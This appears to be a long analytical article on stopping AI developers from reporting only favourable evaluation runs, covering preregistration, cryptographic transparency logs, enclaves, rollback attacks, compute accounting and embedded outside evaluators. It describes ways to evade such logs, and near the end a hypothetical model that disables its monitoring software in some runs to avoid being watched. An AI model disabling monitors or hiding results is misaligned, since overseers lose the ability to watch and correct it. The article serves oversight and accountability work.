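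Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) fell short. The researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes, the ones that decide whether a treatment worked, and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes, about five per trial, without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues did not count changes that the researchers had declared.

They sent a correction letter to the journal for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some editors defended their own judgement about which outcomes to print. One journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

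That defence has some force, because an undeclared change is not necessarily biased. *COMPare* counted discrepancies but did not test whether they made treatments look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies of this question, and in those studies switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

Nobody could have found these discrepancies without the registered plans. But finding them took between one and seven hours per trial, and the journals had not done it. AI evaluations are easier to check because a program can compare a machine-readable test suite with a table of results in seconds, though a person still has to judge whether a declared deviation was reasonable.

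Researchers can also treat registration as a formality. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) surveyed 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease and found that 312 were registered, 63 of them only retrospectively. Readers can't tell from a registration number alone whether a trial was registered in advance, so they may be falsely reassured if they don't check the date.

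### Two kinds of registration in psychology

Psychologists have tried a stricter form of preregistration called the registered report. Researchers submit their plan to a journal before collecting data, reviewers criticise it, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers containing a phrase like "test the hypothesis". The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

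Scheel and colleagues think the registered report format plausibly reduced both the tendency to publish only successes and the false positives from flexible analysis. But researchers chose whether to use the format, and they may have used it for hypotheses they doubted. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies, which would lower the success rate if the original findings were false. The gap in success rates remained nearly as large when direct replications were left out.

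Ordinary preregistration, without the promise of publication, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 on similar topics that had not been preregistered. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers were more than twice as likely to have calculated how many participants they needed.

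This doesn't prove that preregistration fails to curb selective reporting. Van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they looked up the result for each registered hypothesis, while for the others they counted almost every result in the paper, including minor ones that nobody had a reason to inflate. That may explain why their figure for ordinary papers is so far below Scheel and colleagues' 96%. Larger samples also make true effects easier to detect, which could hide a fall in false positives, although adjusting for sample size made no difference.

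With those cautions, the two studies fit the explanation that a plan changes the published record most when somebody has to publish the result. A psychologist can still leave a disappointing preregistered study unpublished, and an AI developer can do the same with a registered evaluation. The closest equivalent of a registered report in AI would be for an outside body to approve the plan and publish the score itself.

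The stricter format of registered reports doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated registered reports and similar ordinary papers. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and no less original.

### How far AI practice has come

A few researchers already preregister AI evaluations, including Panossian, whose study of prompt formats also used a beacon. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has reported using preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. Carro and colleagues also found that the big developers' system cards give very little information about why the developers chose the benchmarks they report, or whether they ran others.

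Official guidance is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three sets of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Developers could write down their plans for all three before a run, but the announcement doesn't mention preregistration.

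*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of how people report AI evaluations. Its public tool gathers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and shows which details are missing. Half of the benchmarks have less than about 11% of the documentation the tool checks for. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the run is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

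Reuel and colleagues' framework includes preregistration as something evaluators should report. However, their tool mainly collects details likely to appear in published documents, and they leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, so an empty entry would not show that the evaluator had no plan. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the run and the developers 0.0%. Developers that do not publish settings such as temperature and prompt after a run are far from publishing them beforehand.

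## Logging every attested run

A preregistered plan lists the runs a developer intends to report, but it doesn't show which other runs the developer made. A log that recorded every run as it happened, whatever the result, would show this. Cryptographers have good ways to stop anyone from secretly changing or deleting an entry in such a log, but making sure that every run gets into it is much harder.

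### How a transparency log works

The best-known transparency logs record certificates, the files browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Companies that issue certificates sometimes give one to an impostor, and a public log lets the site's real owner notice. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the second version of this system, Certificate Transparency, and points out that the same kind of log can hold any data. A log for AI evaluations would hold attestations.

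The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. With seven entries, it hashes each one to get h₁ to h₇, then hashes neighbours together until only one value, the root, remains:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₆₇ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. A change to any entry would change the root.

To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₃, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. A reader hashes the entry to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇ to get a root. If this root equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. These inclusion proofs stay short as the log grows. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes.

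A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had three entries, which was H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃). The operator now supplies h₁₂, h₃, h₄ and h₅₆₇. The reader computes the old root from the first two values and the new root from all four. These can match the saved root and the log's current root only if the first three entries are the same in both versions.

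*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) formally defines this property as a relation between two snapshots, so checking it requires someone to have kept the earlier one. An operator could also maintain two versions of the log and show them to different readers. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Some newer logs have independent witnesses who also sign each root, so the operator can't maintain a second version without their help.

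### Why the log can't show that nothing is missing

A reader of an evaluation log would like to know three things:

- Every entry is the same as when the operator logged it.
- No entry has disappeared since then.
- The developer left no run out.

The inclusion proof establishes the first and the consistency proof the second, but neither establishes the third. Developer A from the earlier example runs a test once and logs the result, while developer B runs it fifty times and logs only the highest score. Each log contains one genuine entry with valid proofs. Any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both developers, so it can't confirm that A logged every run without wrongly confirming the same for B.

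*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this argument in general. One example is the claim that a person approves every external email an AI agent sends. If the audited party could omit a violation without changing any record that someone else keeps, no sound check of the records can confirm the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the omitted event never enters them. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

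Such a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One leaked attestation of a second run would disprove B's statement that it ran the test once, but no number of valid entries could prove A's claim.

Completeness therefore requires a rule about what must be logged and someone other than the developer who can notice a gap. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) similarly argues that a log can carry the necessary records only if the application supplies rules for submitting them. Certificate Transparency has a simple rule. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives website owners and issuers a strong reason to log them. Rejecting unlogged scores would not work as well for evaluations, because the developer would log the scores it wanted to publish and have no reason to log the bad ones.

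Search results can omit entries even when they have been logged. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a logging system for the actions of AI agents and warns that an operator could return only ten of twenty matching entries, all of which would pass every cryptographic check. Readers can avoid this by downloading the whole log. A million entries would take up about half a gigabyte if each were 467 bytes, the size of Figuera's records.

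### When the host blocks the upload

In Attestable Audits, the enclave sends its result to such a log, but a developer could block the result before it gets there. The threat model of Schnabl and colleagues includes attackers who intercept, alter or forge network traffic, but it excludes denial of service, in which an attacker blocks the traffic. This exclusion is common when the attacker is an outsider who wants to cause disruption. But an enclave reaches the network only through its host machine, which the developer may own or rent.

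Suppose a run ends with a bad score and the host drops the upload. The enclave shuts down, and the log has no entry to show that the run happened. The developer can then arrange another audit. The design uses a fresh enclave for each audit, so the new one has no record of the earlier run.

Whoever controls the host can block uploads selectively only if they know or can guess the score beforehand. In a safer design, the enclave would encrypt the upload and release the score to the developer only after receiving an inclusion proof. Whoever controls the host could still block the upload, but they would have to decide without seeing the score. They might guess it from the run's length or from earlier runs on similar questions.

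The auditor could also notice the missing result. It encrypts the secret questions separately for each enclave, so it knows how many enclaves have received the test. The protocol doesn't have the auditor publish this number. If it did, readers could compare the number of enclaves with the number of results.

### Records that begin before the run

A start record lets readers make a similar comparison without relying on the auditor's memory. Before the first question, the enclave writes an entry with the developer's name, the claim under test, the model's hash, the test and a random run number. It sends the entry to an outside party for a countersignature and doesn't begin without one. When the run ends, the enclave logs a finish record with the same number. If the host blocks the finish record, the unmatched start record remains in the log.

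Certificate Transparency offers a precedent in the precertificate, which an issuer can log before issuing the real certificate. Laurie and colleagues treat the precertificate's signature as a binding statement of intent, so the issuer is responsible for a faulty one even if it never issues the certificate. Browsers may also presume that the certificate exists. Readers of an evaluation log could likewise presume that a run with a start record took place.

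The countersignature should come with proof that the entry is already in the log. A certificate log first returns only a signed promise to add the entry within a certain time, and a dishonest operator could break that promise. The enclave can instead wait for an inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed, though this delays the start of every run. This design relies on at least one honest witness and on the chip maker, whose hardware must keep the developer from removing the check. A developer with its own copy of the model and test can still run them on an ordinary computer, where no enclave requires a start record.

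Encrypted test questions narrow that gap. The auditor or benchmark maintainer keeps the key and releases it to an enclave only after checking the enclave's attestation and finding the start record in the log. In Attestable Audits, the auditor already waits for the attestation, so the only new condition is the start record. Without the key, the developer can't run the test anywhere. Readers have to trust the key holder not to give the key or the questions to the developer privately, and the hardware not to leak them. The method doesn't work for public benchmarks. A host might also save an enclave's state after the enclave receives the key, then run the test from that point several times. Each repeat gives the same score if the key holder supplies the random seed with the key and the run is fully deterministic.

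### Run counters and restored states

An enclave can also number its runs and include the number in each signed result. A score numbered 12 shows that eleven runs came before it. But the number has to survive a restart, and it is usually stored on a disk that the host controls. The enclave can encrypt and sign the file, but the host can still keep an old copy and restore it later.

For example, the host copies the disk after run 3 and then allows run 4. If run 4 gives a bad score, the host restores the copy. The restored file is genuine and its signature is valid, so the enclave assigns the number 4 to the next run as well. Security researchers call this a rollback attack.

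The standard defence is a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only go up. The enclave saves the counter's value with its own state and, after a restart, compares the saved value with the counter. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025), early versions of Intel's SGX enclaves included such counters, but the newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV systems don't. Operators have to add a separate security chip or use an outside counter service.

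Counters can also make honest operators look dishonest. If the machine crashes after the counter has gone up but before the disk has saved the new state, the enclave finds a mismatch that looks like an attack, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains. Burke and colleagues point out that operators sometimes have good reasons to restore an old state, such as a faulty software update. Their system, REBOUND, permits authorised rollbacks but records each one in a protected log, so an auditor can see when and why it happened.

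A hardware counter normally belongs to one machine, so a developer with two machines could start again from 1 on the second. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes systems in which a group of enclaves jointly keeps the counter and accepts the value that a majority holds. Readers then have to trust that the developer doesn't control a majority, so different organisations should run the enclaves.

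Even an accurate counter shows only the runs made up to the time it is read. Suppose a developer makes twelve runs and the fourth scores best. If the developer publishes that result with the number 4, readers will think it was chosen from four runs instead of twelve. To prevent this, the developer has to publish a fresh signed reading of the counter along with the score.

### Aborted runs

If the host cuts the power, the enclave has no time to sign a message, so no design can guarantee a record of every abort. In that case, the log can show only that the run started. If readers ignored unfinished runs, the developer could watch a run and hide a bad result by stopping it early. The log's rules therefore have to assign every unfinished run an outcome by a deadline.

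Some researchers already keep registers that account for failed runs. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026), a company's paper about its own memory system for chatbots, counts empty answers as wrong. On one test, four answers came back empty, and Yadav kept them at zero even though a separate experiment retried with a higher output limit. *False Floors* (2026), a study of safety evaluations, has a published register that lists each run as reported in the paper, superseded by a corrected rerun, void, or absent for a stated reason. Readers can compare these registers with the papers, but they have to trust the researchers not to have left any runs out of the registers.

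The strict rule is to count every unfinished run as a failure, as with an unopened commitment. For missing records, Zhao recommends the milder approach of leaving the verdict undecided and reporting the lost record as a separate fault, because an event can happen without being recorded. This is fairer to an operator who had a real crash. But if undecided runs carry no penalty, a developer can turn bad results into undecided ones. If excuses are allowed, somebody also has to judge them, and readers have to trust that person.

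### Twelve starts, nine finishes and one score

Suppose a developer claims that its model scores at least 70% on a test and publishes a verified score of 74%. The log shows that twelve runs started for this claim and nine finished. The nine scores, most of which the developer hasn't published, are 74, 72, 71, 71, 70, 70, 69, 69 and 68. Readers can draw different conclusions depending on how much of this they see.

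| What readers see | Passes they know of | Possible share of the twelve runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The verified score alone | 1 | Unknown, since they don't know there were twelve runs |
| The score and the number of starts and finishes | 1 | 8% to 100% |
| All nine scores | 6 | 50% to 75% |
| All nine scores, with unfinished runs counted as failures | 6 | 50% |

From the counts alone, readers can tell that the developer may have chosen the score, and they can apply the corrections described earlier. With all nine scores, they can also calculate the model's average, 70.4%, which barely reaches the mark that the published score cleared by four points.

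Three of the twelve runs did not finish. If hardware faults normally stop 2% of runs, they would stop three or more out of twelve only about once in 650 times. A higher fault rate would make three faults less surprising, so it helps to know how often runs of other tests fail on the same machines. Figuera suggests regular "heartbeat" records to detect silence. If the enclave logged one every few minutes, readers could see whether the three runs stopped at the beginning or after most of the questions.

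All these inferences assume that the log contains every run started for the claim. If the developer made another forty runs on an ordinary computer, readers would still see only twelve in the log.

### Whose history a run belongs to

Readers can't rely on the model's hash to find all twelve starts in the log, even though every attestation contains it. Changing one of the model's billions of weights in the last decimal place gives it a completely different hash but leaves its behavior almost exactly the same. If the developer did this before each run, the log would contain twelve models with one start each, and the one with the published score would seem to have passed at the first attempt.

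The log should therefore index runs by developer and claim, and record the model's hash within each entry. Readers who look up a company's release and the test it reports will then see all twelve starts and all twelve hashes. The list would also include runs on really different models, such as thirty checkpoints that the developer tested to find the best one. Those runs belong there because the published score is the best of thirty.

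Karamuk and colleagues' scheme allows one commitment per public name, and each receipt also states how many commitments the server holds in the same series. Servers also publish signed lists of all the series under each signing key, but these lists expose extra attempts only if each key belongs to a known organisation. An evaluation log should also count runs by subsidiaries and contractors, because a developer could otherwise have a contractor make the first eleven runs.

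As with commitments, someone other than the developer has to assign the claim names. Otherwise, the developer could file a second set of runs under a slightly different version of the test. In their reporting framework, Reuel and colleagues ask developers whether they ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. Readers could check the answer against a log organized by claim.

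### Accounting for all computation

None of these records covers runs that the developer makes outside the logged environment. If the test is public and the developer has its own GPUs, it can practice on the test as often as it likes before making a logged run. The only general way to detect these unlogged runs is to account for everything the GPUs do.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers using enclaves to log every run. If every run of a model had to pass through software that logs it, and the hardware attested to that software, outsiders could check the logging without seeing users' data. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves for private AI services, so there is already a commercial market for much of the technology. But leading models are too large for a single enclave, and Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware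 itself is hard to audit. The developer would also have to put all its GPUs under this system, including those it uses for research.

Researchers who study how rival countries could verify AI agreements have a proposal that doesn't depend on the AI chips being trustworthy. It has three main steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. They hash the data, sign the hashes and send them to an outside verifier. The developer keeps the data.
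2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure computer on the site.
3. That computer repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the recorded output. It tells the verifier only whether the records are correct and comply with the agreed rules.

The taps are the most mature part, since stock exchanges and security teams already use similar devices. The complete system exists only as a draft design. Its main technical difficulty is repeating a calculation exactly. Small differences in arithmetic can change a model's output, so the developer would have to record details such as how many requests the server processed together. The designers' target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

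Random checks are good at detecting violations that make up a noticeable share of all computing. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all match their records, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of requests have false records. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the secure computer for these checks. zkLLM takes about 803 seconds of GPU time per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, so 3,000 proofs would take about 28 GPU-days.

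Evaluation runs are much harder to catch because they use so little computing. Fifty runs of a 500-question test come to 25,000 requests. If the developer's servers handle a billion requests a day, 3,000 random checks have only a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 120,000 checks, and the proofs for them would take roughly 1,100 GPU-days. The verifier would also have to recognise the request as a test question. If it has a copy of the test, it could have the secure computer search all stored prompts for the questions, but the developer could reword the questions.

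The taps also cover only the data centres the verifier knows about. The thousands of GPUs needed to train a leading model are hard to hide, but a developer could run fifty evaluations on a few rented machines. Compute accounting can therefore make unlogged runs riskier for the developer, especially on a large scale, but it can't rule them out.

### Trade secrets

Even developers who report honestly have reasons to object to a public log. Competitors could learn which abilities a company is testing, how many versions it has trained and how well the failed ones did. A sudden increase in starts might reveal that a release is near. Google's *Transparent Logging* describes a similar problem in logs of software, which may include packages that the public shouldn't have yet. It distinguishes between letting anyone read a log and letting anyone add to it, so an operator can restrict one without the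 other.

The log could show only the number of starts and finishes for each claim. This keeps most details private, but in the example above, readers could not tell whether 8% or 100% of the runs passed.

To seal an entry, the enclave encrypts the record so that only a chosen auditor can read it, then adds it to the public log. The public can check that no sealed entry has changed or disappeared, and the auditor can open them all and report the average. Figuera's system is similar, but only the agent's owner can read each record. Creating a record takes less than half a millisecond of computing, which would be negligible next to an evaluation run. The public can still see some information, including who signed each record and when it entered the log. The developer could also agree with the auditor to delay the public counts until the model's release. Readers then have to trust the auditor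 to open every entry and report what it contains.

### Debugging runs and careful testers

A full log could also hide one important run among hundreds of debugging runs, and it is useful only if somebody reads it. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras whose footage nobody watches.

The usual reply is to declare in advance which runs count. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, includes a run in its main results only if it meets a checklist of criteria, such as having a raw log, a recorded model version and the required number of trials. The benchmark keeps failed and partial runs, gives each one a status and reports it separately when it is informative.

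If only complete runs have to be logged, a developer can try fifty prompts on 499 of the 500 questions, call those runs debugging, and log a complete run with the best prompt. Yadav reports every configuration that the company completed on the full question sets, but the company also ran pilots on difficult questions, which could have guided its choices just as well. A better rule would require developers to log any run that uses real test questions, however few. They could still debug freely on a separate practice set, and if the test questions were encrypted, the key holder could enforce the separation.

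A full log might also make a careful developer who runs a test twenty times to get a precise average look less trustworthy than one who runs it once. Readers can avoid this mistake by comparing the number of starts with the number of published scores. Twenty starts with twenty scores are better evidence than one start with one score, and both are better than twelve starts with one score.

When a developer tests for dangerous abilities, many started runs may show that it searched seriously for them. But a public log, like a duty to disclose, could discourage developers from looking. Sealed entries would reduce this problem for exploratory runs, since an auditor could see that the developer followed up on each alarming result before any of them became public.

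## Outside evaluators and duties to disclose

A developer can keep an evaluation run out of a log by doing it on an ordinary computer, but someone working inside the company might still find the results in a shared folder or hear about them from the engineer who did the run. In the main alternative to cryptographic accounting, the developer therefore gives an independent evaluator enough inside access to see unfavourable results, and the right to report them.

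*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding form of outside evaluation, in which auditors would check leading developers' safety and security claims against non-public records, much as accountants check a company's books. Several of its many authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

An evaluator can prevent selective reporting only if it has access to the bad runs, is independent of the developer, can tell which results matter, and is free to publish them.

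### What inside access reveals

At the end of 2025, most evaluators could only query a model as an ordinary user can, according to Brundage and colleagues. They could do their own evaluation runs but couldn't see the developer's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some risks. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and how much may depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

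Evaluators who have read internal documents have found that the public versions left out unfavourable material. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that a factor above two was plausible. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

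These cases concern how Anthropic summarised its evidence, not how many times it repeated a test. But METR found the gaps by comparing the published account with the evidence the company had. The same comparison would reveal that a company had run a test forty times and published only one score.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions.

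The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gives six METR staff company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture. It can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less access. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish.

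OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors, each working on an agreed question. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

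Neither company's terms, as these sources describe them, give an evaluator the right to a complete list of evaluation runs. The assessors' chances of compiling one themselves vary:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Could it count the developer's evaluation runs? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk team can see | Perhaps, if the internal records are complete |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | At most those belonging to that training run |
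| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts | Only if OpenAI grants more access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant training data and test results | Only within that selection |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | This is not part of its task |

The details about METR and Goodfire come from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

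Transluce can ask for more during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If it asked for every run of a particular test and OpenAI said no, readers would at least learn of the refusal.

### Independence

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the job.

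METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But METR also admits that it left some unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. It omitted these claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls.

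Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of the risk when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, though 春夏冬 reports that it would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run.

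A developer could also report selectively by choosing among auditors. Suppose each of five auditors, working independently, has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If the developer can hire all five and publish one report, the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A public register of audit engagements would let readers see how many auditors a developer had hired.

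### Competence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to audit yet. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on it.

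This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to judge whether a model is safe, but a less serious one for an auditor who has to find out how often the developer ran a test. Counting runs is ordinary investigative work, using job records, stored outputs and interviews. Skill matters again when the auditor decides which runs belong to the same claim and whether the developer had good reason to discard a run. An auditor who is good at reading transcripts may know little about the company's computing systems, so the team needs people with each skill.

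### Freedom to publish

In METR's pilot with four companies, each company could leave unannounced until it had approved the release of its non-public information. A company could therefore see how the assessment was going before deciding whether to stay. If one had left, readers would not have known, so they could not have treated its absence as bad news. Transluce avoided this problem by announcing its OpenAI pilot, including the scope and the expected report, before the work began.

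A company can also let an evaluator publish its conclusions but redact the evidence for them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the agreed categories in its announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what the missing evidence shows.

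Two of OpenAI's restrictions could keep a bad run out of even an honest public report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the report would omit the worst runs if they involved such a model, though the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it, even if an engineer mentioned thirty unreported runs, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement.

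### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less on the company's statements, with more internal access and a view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
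| AAL-3 | On fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | On so little from the company that the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An auditor with this access can ask how many times the company ran a test, but has to believe the answer unless a document contradicts it. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the answer with internal records. Only at AAL-4 could readers rule out a second set of runs that the company had deliberately hidden.

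A higher audit level doesn't help if the company chooses what the audit measures. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of just checking the company's. Auditors could then preregister the ones they set.

### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can decline to renew them. Legal duties last longer, but they mostly cover risk assessments rather than individual runs.

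California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its own safety framework and their results. A developer could summarise forty runs in one sentence, and the duty doesn't cover tests outside the framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might apply to a developer that presents its best run as typical, even if the run is real.

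New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments modelled largely on California's law.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give the EU's AI Office all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding systemic risk. They also agree to describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and scored the tests, and to supply a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A developer could still leave out an abandoned run by deciding that it was not relevant. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

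The three also differ in the risks they cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the two state laws fully cover only information security.

California's disclosure duty would let a developer report the overall result of its assessment and leave out the individual runs. The EU code comes closest to requiring every result, but it doesn't give the regulator an independent count of runs to check the reported results against.

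### Forty runs, three of them bad

Suppose a developer gives a model a long programming job forty times to see whether it will switch off the software that monitors it. The model disables the monitor in three runs and leaves it alone in the other 37, and the developer publishes a valid proof of one of those 37.

If all forty runs had to go through a log with start records, readers can see that 39 results are missing. If the log includes the results, they can also see that the model misbehaved in 7.5% of runs. But they can't tell from the scores alone what happened in the three bad runs. The monitor may have crashed by itself in one, while in another the model may have written in its reasoning that it wanted to avoid being watched. An outside evaluator can read the transcripts and question the engineers, and may discover ten more runs that never reached the log.

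How much the evaluator learns depends on who selects the material. If the evaluator picks ten of the forty runs at random,

chance of seeing at least one bad run = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%.

It takes 25 runs to raise this above 95%. If the developer picks the runs, or lists only the 37 good ones, the evaluator may see no bad runs, however many it reads.

| | Complete run log | Outside evaluator |
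|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Forty, if the developer could not run the test elsewhere | Forty, if the internal records are complete |
| Explanation of the bad runs | None beyond the recorded results | Transcripts, code and interviews |
| Runs outside the log | Invisible | Possible to find, with luck or a helpful employee |
| Whom readers must trust | The chip maker, the log's witnesses and whoever holds the test key | The evaluator, and the developer's use of its redaction rights |
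| What the developer can suppress | Results, unless the log publishes them, but not the number of starts | Evidence it is allowed to redact |

The evaluator's explanation may be more useful than the exact count in this test, because even one deliberate attempt to disable a monitor is important. Readers mostly need the count and the average when the result is a benchmark score that the developer could raise by trying forty seeds.

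### An auditor with a sealed log

The two methods work better together. Suppose the public log holds the forty runs as sealed entries that only the auditor can open. The auditor reads the three bad transcripts and publishes a report with the totals and the log's root hash, so readers can confirm that the report covers all forty entries. The developer can't remove runs from the log after learning what the auditor wants to see.

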